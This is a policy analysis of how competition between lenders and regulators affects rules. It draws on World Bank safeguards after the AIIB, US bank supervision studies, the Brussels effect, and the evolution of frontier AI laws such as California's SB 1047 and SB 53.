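Some companies that made the Seoul commitments did little to carry them out. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. The nonprofit SaferAI graded the risk management of companies with published frameworks, and the highest score was only 34%. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Advocates of stricter rules produced some of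 these grades, which don't show how companies have behaved since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### Did Brussels export its rules?

CSIS argues that the rules in Europe and America evolved together, and that the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules, does not explain their similarity. Much of its evidence concerns the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill. Soon after the governor vetoed it, Bengio began chairing one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the California report that preceded SB 53. Many of the same companies and campaign groups took part in both Europe and America.

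The dates also support CSIS. California's legislators introduced SB 1047, which required a written safety protocol, in February 2024, months before work on the Code began. The state laws contain none of the EU's distinctive provisions, such as its lower threshold, its broader range of harms or its power of designation, though California briefly considered a weaker form of designation. If the states had copied the EU, their laws would probably include some of these provisions.

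However, CSIS has a reason to play down European influence. Its report urges the US government to build on the state laws rather than treat them as imports from the EU, and that argument would be harder to make in Washington if the EU had inspired them. The movement of experts also can't show which way a particular idea travelled. California passed SB 53 two months after the EU published the Code, and both base incident-reporting deadlines on severity. California could have borrowed such details even if the main structure was American. Comparing legal texts also doesn't show whether companies follow the Code worldwide because running one process is cheaper than running two.

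Assessment rules influenced one another as they developed up to September 2025, but New York and Illinois later copied California directly. A Massachusetts bill took the same approach, and CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" once it became law. Illinois still went further than California by adding a yearly audit. In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law with the same core elements as the state laws. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

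## What theory predicts when regulators or lenders compete

A government that wants to build a dam can often compare lenders. It will accept strict safeguards from one of them only while doing so is better than its outside option, the best alternative it has if it refuses. If this bargaining argument is right, a new lender with lighter rules puts pressure on other lenders to relax theirs. Some trade scholars expect the opposite, because companies that want to sell in a large, strict market may follow its rules everywhere.

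### The bargain between a lender and a borrower

Suppose a project is worth 10 to a borrower, in any unit of money. A strict lender charges 2 for the loan, and its safeguards cost the borrower *s* in studies, compensation and delay. The borrower keeps:

10 − 2 − *s*

If nobody else will lend, refusing the loan means having no project and gaining nothing. The borrower therefore accepts any *s* up to 8.

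Now a rival offers to finance the same project for 4, with safeguards that cost 1. The borrower would keep 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, so the strict lender must leave it at least 5 as well. That limits *s* to 3, which is much less than 8 but still three times what the rival demands.

The strict lender's approval may also be worth something in itself, as it was to the World Bank clients who used it to raise money elsewhere. If approval is worth 2 to the borrower, the limit rises from 3 to 5. In general, when a rival is available:

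limit on *s* = rival's price − strict lender's price + cost of rival's safeguards + value of approval

Once a rival lender has made an offer, the borrower gets the project either way, so the project's value no longer affects how strict a lender's rules the borrower will accept. A government with a superb dam site has no more reason to put up with strict rules than one with a mediocre site.

| **Situation** | **Most that the strict safeguards can cost** |
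|---|---|
| No rival | 8 |
| Rival charges 4, with safeguards costing 1 | 3 |
| Same rival, and the strict lender's approval is worth 2 | 5 |
| Same rival, but it charges only 2 | 1 |
| Same rival, but it has money for only one project in five | 7 |

The last row shows the case where a borrower who turns down the strict lender has a one-in-five chance of getting the rival's loan and otherwise has no project. The borrower's outside option is then worth only 1 on average.

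Theory predicts that rules will weaken most where a rival lender is large and offers cheap loans, and least where the strict lender itself offers cheap loans or a valued seal of approval. A regulator has no cheap loans to offer, but access to a large market can serve the same purpose.

These figures are upper limits. If the strict lender's safeguards cost only 2 before the rival arrived, it has no need to change them. A stable middle-income country can raise money in several places, while a very poor one often can't, so a lender with a single rule for all borrowers has to lose some of the middle-income ones or relax the rule for everyone. The lender may also prefer losing a client to weakening its rules, especially if it has more applicants than money.

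When the AIIB was being set up, people disagreed about how hard lenders would have to compete. GlobalMarkets' *Project pressure* (2015) reports the Chinese view that Asia had vast unmet demand for infrastructure, so the new bank would finance projects that would otherwise go unfunded. But it also cites the ratings agency Moody's, which found plenty of money and too few projects in stable, creditworthy countries, while riskier countries still struggled to borrow. If Moody's was right, competition should have weakened safeguards mainly for more creditworthy borrowers.

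The same article shows borrowers making the bargaining argument themselves. The World Bank director for Bangladesh, Bhutan, India and Sri Lanka objected that the Bank's proposed new standards would make doing business with it "more and more difficult and costly".

### How far a race to the bottom can go

In a race to the bottom, bodies that compete for the same clients, investment or firms successively weaken their rules. The law professor William Cary used the phrase "race for the bottom" in 1974, quoted in the law review article *The Race to the Middle* (2025), to describe US states, above all Delaware, competing to register companies. Delaware's defenders reply that companies register there because its law works well, which would make this competition a race to the top.

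In the loan example, the strict lender stops cutting its safeguards before they reach zero. Suppose it cuts them to 3, and the rival responds by cutting its own to zero. The strict lender must then go down to 2, but no further, because its loan is still cheaper by 2 and the rival has no safeguards left to cut. If the strict lender's approval is worth another 2, it can stop at 4. Both lenders would end up at zero only if they charged the same price and neither's approval was worth anything. The rival could also cut its price, but so could the strict lender, whose shareholders would then be paying for the stricter safeguards.

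The rival bank may also have reasons to keep some safeguards. Jacob Kirkegaard of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told GlobalMarkets that the AIIB would need to sell bonds, and that private investors would be unlikely to lend to a bank that ignored environmental and social harm. Petra Kjell of the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank, had hoped that the World Bank would respond to competition by specialising in high standards, but she saw it moving towards lower ones.

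Races between governments seem to be uncommon. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate law and banking. They argue that a race occurs only if firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. These conditions were rarely both met. More often, politics within each place led to different rules. When rules did converge, governments had usually agreed on them or copied one another.

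This is good evidence against assuming that every weak rule results from a race. It is weaker evidence about loans, because a finance ministry can change lenders far more easily than a company can move a steelworks. Common minimum standards may also partly explain the limited evidence of a race, because they prevent rivals from offering anything weaker. Swire argues that competition between US states would probably cause significant failures in environmental protection if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

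### Why strict rules can spread

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in 1995. California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules. A company that wants to sell there must meet those rules, and it may find it cheaper to make everything to the same standard than to run separate production lines. Its products then meet California's rules even in places that never adopted them.

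Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, applies this idea to the European Union and calls the result the Brussels effect. She gives five conditions for it:

- The market is large enough that companies can't afford to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The government wants strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers.
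- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to follow several.

A numerical example illustrates the last condition. Suppose a company earns 20 a year in a strict market and 80 elsewhere. Following the strict rule only in that market costs 9, made up of 4 for compliance and 5 for maintaining two versions of its products. Following it worldwide costs 7. The company follows the rule worldwide, because 7 is less than both the 9 it would pay to keep two versions and the 20 it would lose by leaving the market. But if maintaining two versions cost only 1, the total for keeping both would fall to 5, and the company would follow the rule only in the strict market.

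Bradford also describes cases where the effect fails. An EU directive on recycling cars and limiting toxic metals in them had little influence on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many there, adapted. She adds that a European tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centres, because money moves much more easily than consumers do.

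Companies that have paid to meet a strict rule may then lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors at home. Vogel and Bradford therefore predict that companies will change their practices first and that laws elsewhere may follow. Bradford argues that companies can go on obeying European rules even in countries that never adopt them.

According to Bradford, the political scientist Daniel Drezner expects rival standards when great powers disagree, with each power looking for allies. Bradford expects the stricter standard to win wherever her five conditions hold. The difference matters for AI because Washington and Brussels disagree about how much to regulate.

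*The Race to the Middle* predicts that US states will converge on moderate rules. Companies ask for rules they already know, and compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them. A state with mainstream rules also gives Congress less reason to step in.

The bargaining argument and the Brussels effect can both be right, because they apply to different choices. A borrower can turn down a strict lender and still fund its project through another, but a car manufacturer that leaves Europe loses its European customers, even if other countries have lighter rules.

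### What happened when US bank supervisors took turns

American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, or licence, which determines who supervises them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared state and federal supervisors who examined the same banks. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. A bank could not choose who came next, so differences between the supervisors' ratings were unlikely to reflect banks picking the more lenient one.

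Supervisors rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades in the sample and state supervisors made 38%, although both applied the same rules. State supervisors made more of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades.

The gap grew when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate made its supervisors about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. States that spent more of their supervision budget on training were less lenient. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them.

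States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, though this correlation can't show that leniency caused them. State supervisors disputed some of the data. They also complained of bias, because two of the four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks when the state supervisors' association sent its formal response (CSBS 2012).

This study is better evidence about leniency than about competition, because the supervisors took turns and banks couldn't choose between them. Agarwal and colleagues say that their findings can't settle whether competing regulators are a good idea. They found that more banks opened in or relocated to states with lenient supervisors, which fits the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions. But a state that is lenient with its banks to protect local jobs may not be trying to attract new ones.

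*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) comes closer to testing competition, since most bank supervisors are funded by fees from the banks they oversee. Among national banks with a middling rating of 3, about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter had a better rating at their next examination, compared with a third of those that stayed. Banks that switched from state to national charters also did better than those that kept their state charters.

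Supervisors are supposed to turn away weak banks, so the banks that switched may have been healthier. Rezende accounted for this by using differences in supervisors' fees, which lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Switching still improved ratings considerably, whichever direction banks moved. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were more likely to fail later, which suggests their new supervisors had rated them too generously.

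Colonial Bank switched from a national to a state charter in 2008, while its national supervisor was trying to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009. But banks can have better reasons to switch. The Richmond Fed quotes a law professor who says small banks liked state supervisors because they were closer and gave more customised attention.

In 2009 the federal supervisors' joint council responded to the problem by restricting banks' option to switch charters, stating that a switch must not undermine current or planned action against a bank (FFIEC 2009). Competing supervisors can do this without changing the rules that banks must follow, but only if they cooperate with each other.

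### Why an AI developer differs from a borrower

A government building a road usually borrows from one lender, or from several that agree on common rules. But a frontier AI developer sells in Europe, California and many other places at once, and must follow the rules in each, even when the rules elsewhere are lighter.

Suppose the company that earns 20 in a strict market and 80 elsewhere is an AI developer. If it rejects the strict market's rules, it loses the 20 and keeps the 80. It should therefore accept rules that cost it up to 20, whatever other governments' rules cost it. A lenient government doesn't change this limit, whereas a lenient rival cut the limit from 8 to 3 in the loan example, so competition has to weaken AI rules in less direct ways.

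**Threats to withhold products.** A developer can threaten to keep a model out of a strict market or release it there months late. Suppose a government values a rule at 6 and puts the harm to its citizens from losing the model at 30. It should give way if it believes the chance of losing the model is above 20% (6/30). A bluff works as well as a real threat if officials can't tell the difference, and they often can't. Lamoreaux writes in *Antitrust Regulation* that her survey with Carruthers began when she asked a speaker at a meeting whether he and his colleagues could assess such threats, and he replied that they needed scholars' help with that question.

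**Threats to move investment.** A company can move its data centres and offices more easily than its customers. Relocating does not exempt it from a law that covers anyone selling in a jurisdiction, such as the EU AI Act, but a government may still weaken the law to keep the jobs. The bank study suggests that concern about losing jobs could also affect enforcement, particularly in a recession. California, where several leading developers are based, has more of these jobs to lose than a state with no such developers.

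If a rule would cost a developer $50 million a year for five years, spending $10 million on lobbying against it pays off when this raises the chance of defeat by more than 4 percentage points (10/250). Lobbying can also strengthen rules, because a developer that already runs expensive tests for Europe has some reason to want its American competitors to run them too.

**Fear of a foreign rival.** A rule that covers everyone who sells in a market should not put domestic companies at a disadvantage there, because foreign companies must follow it too. Politicians may worry more about sales in other countries or about military power, where a rival that skipped the tests could get ahead. A regulator also has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's parameters but has no staff or assets in the regulator's market, so the rule falls mainly on companies with staff or assets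 there.

The Brussels effect should also be stronger for tests than for safeguards or disclosure. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen gives the same result wherever it is run, so a developer that runs it for European regulators has the result for other markets too. But a developer can easily restrict a filter to European users, or send its full Model Report to the EU's AI Office and publish only a summary elsewhere. It can even launch in America while the European assessment is still under way.

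### Evidence that would support or refute each prediction

| **Prediction** | **Evidence for it** | **Evidence against it** |
|---|---|---|
| **A lenient rival weakens a strict lender's rules** | The lender relaxes its rules or enforcement after the rival appears, mainly for borrowers the rival would serve | Borrowers with and without access to the rival face the same change, or no change |
| **Low prices, a large market or valued approval protect strict rules** | Strict rules last longest where these advantages are greatest | Rules weaken just as much there as elsewhere |
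| **Race to the bottom** | Clients move to the more lenient body, and competitors answer each other's cuts | Few clients move, or rules settle well above the minimum |
| **California and Brussels effects** | Companies follow the strict rule worldwide, including where no law requires it | Companies keep separate versions, or leave the strict market |
| **Race to the middle** | Strict and lenient states both move towards a common, moderate text | States stay far apart, or converge on the strictest or weakest rule |
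| **AI rules weaken through threats, lobbying and fear of rivals** | Governments weaken rules after specific threats or campaigns, or because of a foreign competitor, though developers keep selling there | Governments keep their rules despite such pressure, or weaken them for unrelated reasons |

State and federal bank supervisors applied identical rules and reached different ratings, so a lender or regulator could weaken its policy in practice without changing the text. Researchers would therefore need to look at screening decisions, inspections and fines as well as written rules.

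Timing helps rule out some explanations, but a lender may relax its rules to keep its clients before an announced rival opens. Comparing borrowers is more informative. If the World Bank relaxed its safeguards because of the AIIB, the change should be greatest in countries that could borrow from the AIIB for the same kind of project.

AI developers' threats to leave are the hardest to study. When a threat succeeds, the government weakens its rule and the developer stays, so nobody learns whether it would have left. Cases where the government keeps its rule provide better evidence, because the developer then has to leave or show that it was bluffing.

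## What happened to lending safeguards when rival lenders appeared

In August 2016, seven months after the AIIB opened, the World Bank's board approved the Environmental and Social Framework to replace its safeguard policies. The framework relied more on borrowers' own laws and let borrowers do some of the work after project approval. Critics saw this as the response that the bargaining argument predicts when a rival with lighter procedures arrives.

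Competition could have affected the Bank in three ways, which people often treat as one. Borrowers might have taken projects to other lenders. The Bank might have attached fewer policy conditions to its loans, such as requiring a government to reform its electricity prices, or done less to protect people and the environment from the projects it financed. There is fairly good evidence that the Bank lost projects, mixed evidence that it cut conditions, and little evidence that competition weakened its safeguards.

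### The old rules and the new framework

The framework contains a policy for the Bank and ten standards for borrowers. *Safeguard Reforms at the World Bank* (Priester, 2020) describes how it shifted responsibility from the Bank to the borrower and added protections that the old policies lacked.

| | **Safeguard policies** | **2016 framework** |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose rules apply** | The Bank's, except in a pilot programme from 2005 | The borrower's own laws can do part of the work if the Bank finds them good enough |
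| **Timing** | Most assessment and planning came before approval | Some can follow approval, on an agreed timetable |
| **Bank's duty** | To "ensure" that the borrower carries out an acceptable assessment | Mostly to "require" one |
| **Risk levels** | A, B and C | High, substantial, moderate and low |
| **Coverage** | No policy on labour | A labour standard, and new language on discrimination and disability |

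The pilot programme shows how the Bank can rely on national law. Staff compared a country's laws with the Bank's principles, checked how well the country's agencies applied those laws, and asked the government to fill any gaps. Checking practice matters because a country can have good laws but barely enforce them. Vietnam, for example, passed a new law on impact assessment in 2005. Five years later, the Asian Development Bank rated the country's legal framework 62% equivalent to its own safeguards, but local agencies had little capacity to enforce the law.

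The Bank also wanted to move effort from preparing projects to supervising them. It had good reason, since its evaluators had found in 2010 that it prepared projects much better than it supervised them. But the Bank has the most leverage before it pays out any money. Priester describes a forestry project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, under the old rules, whose first assessment left out the Pygmy communities living in the forest. The Inspection Panel warned in that case that a safeguard postponed during design "may become an unapplied measure".

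The change from "ensure" to "require" could weaken the Panel, which judges Bank staff against the wording of the Bank's rules. A duty to ensure an acceptable assessment arguably lasts until the borrower has produced one, but staff who only have to require an assessment could treat their part as finished once they have done so. The Panel raised this change in its 2015 comments on a draft.

The framework is clearly stricter about protecting workers. Under the old policies, a worker hurt by unsafe conditions on a Bank-financed road had no labour safeguard to cite in a complaint.

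### Dilution or modernisation

Nineteen campaign groups objected that the final draft of the framework weakened protection. The framework moved thresholds for greenhouse gas emissions into non-binding guidance and required some pollution measures only where they were "technically and financially feasible". It also accepted biodiversity offsets, which let a borrower destroy habitat in one place and make up for it in another. A campaigner who monitors the Asian Development Bank said that it still required 120 days of public comment on impact assessments and that the World Bank had dropped this rule.

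Priester connects the reform with pressure on the World Bank to keep its leading position, because newer lenders with looser standards might attract some of its borrowers. But the only source she cites for this is a campaign group's comments on the AIIB's draft safeguards, which can't show why the World Bank's board acted. Another reason she gives is that international aid agreements in 2005 and 2008 had called for donors to work through recipient countries' own systems, in the hope that governments would build up their agencies by using them.

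Dann and Riegner read the reform as a compromise between old and new powers. Borrowing governments had little say in the first safeguards, which were adopted despite opposition from countries such as India and China. In 2016 Western donors, China, India and poorer borrowers all accepted the new package, after consultations that included campaign groups. Borrowers wanted the greater reliance on national law, and the newly covered subjects met some of the campaigners' demands. Dann and Riegner also say the compromise took shape "in the shadow of" competitors like the AIIB, so modernisation and competition could both have contributed.

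The dates are evidence against the simplest version of the dilution argument. The Bank's four-year consultation began before China proposed the AIIB in 2013, and the pilot on national laws began in 2005. But the AIIB could have influenced the later drafts, and Chinese state banks were competing for borrowers well before the AIIB existed.

A duty to protect workers also doesn't seem like a concession to a borrower that finds the Bank too demanding, though the text alone doesn't show how strictly the Bank enforces that duty.

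### Projects that went elsewhere

*The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2023) gives the best evidence that the Bank lost business. It counts the Bank's new infrastructure projects in 155 countries from 1992 to 2019. Thirty-one of those countries were developing countries that had helped found the AIIB despite public opposition from the United States.

The AIIB's founders had long borrowed for more projects than other countries, and the two groups had followed different trends, so a simple comparison before and after 2016 could mislead. The researchers used a statistical model, fitted to past borrowing by founders and other countries, to predict how many projects the founders would have started without the AIIB. Their main version also accounts for income, population, debt and several political factors, and covers 102 countries, including 26 founders.

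From 2016 to 2019 these founders started an average of 2.28 Bank infrastructure projects a year, 0.66 fewer than the model predicted. The proportional fall is:

0.66 / (2.28 + 0.66) ≈ 22%

The estimate's uncertainty range is about 0.26 to 1.06 projects, or roughly 10% to 32%. The decline was largest in 2017, and by 2019 the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. The decline may have been temporary, and the pandemic makes the 2020 figures hard to interpret.

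Several checks support the result. The researchers found no fall before 2016, even when they set the model's start date two years too early. In non-infrastructure sectors, which the AIIB did not then finance, the founders took on as many Bank projects as predicted. Countries that joined the AIIB after the founders showed no similar fall.

The United States had little power to punish the AIIB's founders by blocking their World Bank loans. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2022), in *Supporting Information for The Impact of China’s AIIB on the World Bank*, report that the World Bank's board approved at least 558 of the 564 proposals that the United States did not support between 2004 and 2019. A Bank specialist posted to one founding country told the researchers that the Bank's review process was "too tedious" and that the local office had tried to win projects back.

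The AIIB took an average of seven months to move a project from concept to approval, while the World Bank took more than two years from concept to first payment. The World Bank figure includes an extra stage, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in speed.

It's less certain that the AIIB itself caused the fall, because the fall also appears among founding members that had not yet borrowed from it, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The researchers suggest that these governments were pressing the World Bank to reform, or were waiting for AIIB loans. Another possibility is that they were borrowing from Chinese state banks, whose lending the model doesn't include.

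That lending was far larger than the AIIB's. *China's Economic Initiatives and their Impact on Environmental Governance of Global Infrastructure* (Chen, 2023) compares four development banks in Asia with China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure financed by Chinese state banks and companies. In 2019 the Initiative supplied 65% of the total, the World Bank 12.2% and the AIIB 3.2%. Kazakhstan received $9.45 billion from the Initiative between 2016 and 2022, while its borrowing from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank fell to very little after 2016.

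A lost project also doesn't show that safeguards drove the borrower away. The borrower may have wanted a faster decision, less policy advice or closer relations with China. The researchers found no clear fall in the amount founders borrowed from the Bank for infrastructure, though they are more confident that founders started fewer projects.

Coal power shows that a lender can keep a strict rule and accept the loss of business. The Asian Development Bank stopped funding coal plants in 2013, and the World Bank had long since stopped financing them directly, although its private-sector arm had indirect links to some. Neither bank returned to coal to compete with China's Belt and Road Initiative, which was involved in at least 240 coal projects in 25 countries. In 2021, after diplomatic pressure, China's president, Xi Jinping, promised to start no new coal plants abroad, which brought China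 closer to the stricter lenders' position on coal.

### Conditions on loans

Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, compared the conditions on World Bank loans to 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 with the aid those countries received from China and other donors. The Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to loans for countries that also received Chinese aid. The bargaining argument predicts this, since those countries had another source of funding.

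China did not choose its partners at random, however. It may have favoured countries with growing exports of oil or minerals, which needed the Bank less and would have faced fewer conditions anyway. Hernandez's data also end before the AIIB opened.

The 2022 supplement by Qian and colleagues tests whether AIIB founders received easier terms from the World Bank. It covers 835 World Bank projects from 2005 to 2019 that supported government policies, and counts the reforms each government had to complete before a project could begin. Founders faced about as many reforms as other borrowers. In the simplest comparison, their reforms covered about 18% fewer policy areas, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for income, population and other factors.

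A second test in the supplement, using another team's data on 766 projects, shows no significant link between Chinese aid and either the number of reforms or the range of policies they covered. This suggests that Hernandez's result may not hold everywhere, but it doesn't refute his study, which covered one continent over a longer period.

Clark (2022), in *Bargain Down or Shop Around?*, applies the bargaining argument to the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. He finds that countries that can borrow from another emergency lender can get lighter conditions. These countries may also have powerful allies on the Fund's board, whose influence is hard to separate from the effect of the alternative lender.

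Together these studies give some support to the idea that borrowers get easier terms when they can borrow elsewhere. But the conditions they count concern matters such as budgets, banks and government policy, and none of the studies measures safeguards. The Bank could ask a government for fewer reforms and still insist on a full resettlement plan for its next dam.

### Higher marks for finished projects

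The Bank might also compete by rating project results more generously. When a project ends, Bank staff rate its outcome on a six-point scale, and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews the rating. In the conference paper *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) examined staff ratings for 3,192 projects in 138 countries between 2007 and 2020. They compared the change in founders' ratings after 2016 with the change elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for project type.

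Founders' ratings rose by about 0.11 points relative to other countries'. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Few projects moved from unsatisfactory to satisfactory.

The rise was larger, at about 0.2 points, for projects funded by IDA. IDA considers past performance when it divides money among the poorest countries, so a higher rating can bring a government more money. Other projects showed no clear change. Staff also gave founders' governments better marks for their own performance, while the marks for the Bank's performance barely changed.

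The independent evaluators lower almost 30% of staff ratings. When they worked only from documents, they lowered founders' ratings about as often as anyone else's, but when they visited projects, they were 37 to 39 percentage points less likely to lower a founder's rating than another's. That difference is large, since they lower 49% of ratings on average after such visits, but it comes from only 348 projects, which the evaluators had not chosen at random.

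The researchers couldn't observe how good the projects really were. They argue that the evaluators must have been lenient too, because strict evaluators would have lowered more of the founders' ratings if staff had inflated them. But evaluators would also have left the ratings alone if the founders' projects had improved.

The researchers' interviews bear more directly on safeguards. A senior economist in one of the Bank's country offices said that competition from lenders like the AIIB put more pressure on staff to lend, and that they "may be inclined to relax certain standards". This is weak evidence that staff did relax standards, since it is one person's account of what colleagues might do. A former specialist at headquarters knew of no case in which relations with a government had affected a rating. The Bank already had an "approval culture" in 1992, long before the AIIB existed, so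 rivals may have strengthened an old habit.

### Riskier projects or weaker rules

Competition can change what a lender finances as well as the terms it sets. Zeitz (2021), in *Emulate or Differentiate?*, compared World Bank lending across countries with different amounts of Chinese aid. She classified each project by its largest sector and found that infrastructure made up a larger share of the Bank's projects in countries that received more Chinese aid. The Bank may have been trying to offer what China offered, or countries with bad roads may have asked both lenders for help.

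Roads and dams usually do more damage than teacher training, so a shift towards infrastructure would make the Bank's projects riskier on average even if its safeguards stayed the same. This complicates Chen's study, the only one of these studies designed to measure safeguards directly.

Chen scored each project by its risk category, with 1 for Category A (the most dangerous), 2 for B and 3 for C. He then averaged the scores for each lender and year, and treated a lower average as a sign of weaker environmental protection.

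| **Average score** | **2011** | **2013** | **2015** | **2017** | **2019** | **2020** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World Bank** | 2.30 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 2.01 | 1.91 |
| **Asian Development Bank (environment)** | 2.03 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.24 | No figure |
| **AIIB** | Not open | Not open | Not open | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.09 |

The World Bank's average fell from 2.20 in 2010–2015 to 2.04 in 2016–2020. Chen concludes that the Bank lowered its environmental safeguards.

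The score doesn't support that conclusion, because a risk category records how much harm staff expect from a project, not how well the borrower must control that harm. A Category A dam scores 1 whether its resettlement plan is excellent or terrible. Chen says his data cover infrastructure projects, which reduces the problem of comparing dams with teacher training, but a lender can still move from repairing roads to building new ones.

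Better screening can lower the score. The Bank's 2010 evaluation found that staff had put eight of the 28 riskiest projects in Category B when they probably belonged in A. Moving those eight to A would have meant stricter treatment of dangerous projects, but it would have lowered the average for all 97 projects in the sample by 8/97, or 0.08, which is half the fall Chen reports. A bank that hid its risks by putting every dam in Category B would score higher.

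Chen's own percentages suggest that something similar may have happened. With his scoring, the average can be written as:

average = 2 − share in Category A + share in Category C

Between 2014 and 2020, Category A grew from 10.9% to 14.3% of the Bank's projects and Category B from 66.6% to 80.5%. If the rest were in Category C, the harmless category, its share fell from about 22% to 5%, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall in the average. Only Category C projects were exempt from further assessment, so a larger share of the Bank's projects faced some environmental scrutiny in 2020 than in 2014.

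The timing also fits poorly with Chen's explanation. The Bank's average fell by 0.18 between 2011 and 2015, before the AIIB opened, and by only 0.11 between 2015 and 2019. The new framework did not apply to new projects until October 2018, so it can't explain the average's fall to 2.07 by 2017. The framework also replaced the three categories with four risk levels, which don't match Chen's three-point scale.

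Comparing borrowers also gives no sign that competition affected the scores. The average score fell by 0.29 in countries that belonged to the AIIB in 2015 and by 0.31 in those that didn't. It fell somewhat more in Belt and Road countries than elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Asian Development Bank faced the same rivals, and its average score rose slightly.

These comparisons can't rule out an effect of competition. After accounting for economic differences, Chen's estimate for AIIB members has a margin of error of about 0.37 in either direction, more than twice the Bank's overall fall. Because the Bank has one set of safeguards, relaxing them to keep India would also relax them for countries that had never considered the AIIB. Qian and colleagues similarly argue in their paper on ratings that other borrowers would notice easier standards for the founders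 and demand the same.

Chen reaches a similar view. He doubts that a race to the bottom explains the fall, since the fall appeared everywhere, and suggests that the Bank feared Chinese dominance of development finance, though he has no direct evidence of that fear. A better test would compare similar projects, such as mid-sized dams, from before and after 2018, looking at what the Bank demanded, how often its staff visited and whether displaced families recovered their incomes.

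### Safeguards and complaint bodies up to 2026

The statistical studies end in 2020 or earlier, when many of the Bank's projects still followed the old safeguards. They can't show how the framework has worked since then or whether competition explains more recent reforms.

The rules of the other large lenders in Asia have become stricter in some ways in that time, at least on paper. The AIIB added publication deadlines in 2021, and the Asian Development Bank's new framework added a labour standard.

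The World Bank Group also plans to merge its two complaint bodies. One is the Accountability Mechanism, which the Bank created in 2020 to house the Inspection Panel and a new mediation service. The other is the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which hears complaints about the International Finance Corporation and the Group's insurer for private investors.

A single body could help people who don't know which part of the Group paid for the project that harmed them. It could also be weaker than either existing body, depending on whose procedures it keeps. The Ombudsman can investigate on its own, while the Inspection Panel needs the board's approval. If the merged body needed the board's approval for each investigation, people harmed by private projects would lose a protection they have now.

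None of the studies of competition links the merger to rival lenders, and a wish to avoid running two similar offices could explain it just as well.

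## How competition has changed the rules on frontier AI

Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York and Colorado weakened AI bills or laws before they took effect, and the European Union postponed some of the duties it imposes. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their own safety policies. Over the same period, Illinois added a yearly audit requirement, and by September 2026 both companies were asking for stricter rules.

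Politicians and companies often explained these changes by pointing to a rival state, country or firm. As with the World Bank's safeguards, these explanations need checking, because legislators also drop clauses for other reasons, such as opposition from lobbyists, high costs or doubts that the clauses would work.

### How California's SB 1047 became SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on outside auditors and required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Developers would have been liable for harm their models caused, but the later bill left this out, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would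 have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard and that the technology industry lobbied intensely against it. Some opponents warned that AI work would leave the state, including OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs would go elsewhere. Wiener replied that moving would not help a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. Nancy Pelosi, whose 1989 amendment had pressed development banks to assess their projects, argued that the bill would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

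Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) notes near the start that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He could have addressed this by asking for a broader bill, yet the law he signed a year later also concentrates on the largest companies. Industry opposition and the fear of losing investment therefore probably mattered more than the message suggests.

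Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not at first require developers to be able to shut down their models or to have them evaluated by outsiders. He added the evaluation requirement in July 2025, after the experts Newsom had appointed recommended third-party assessments. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that the July text also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but did not require them to keep that ability.

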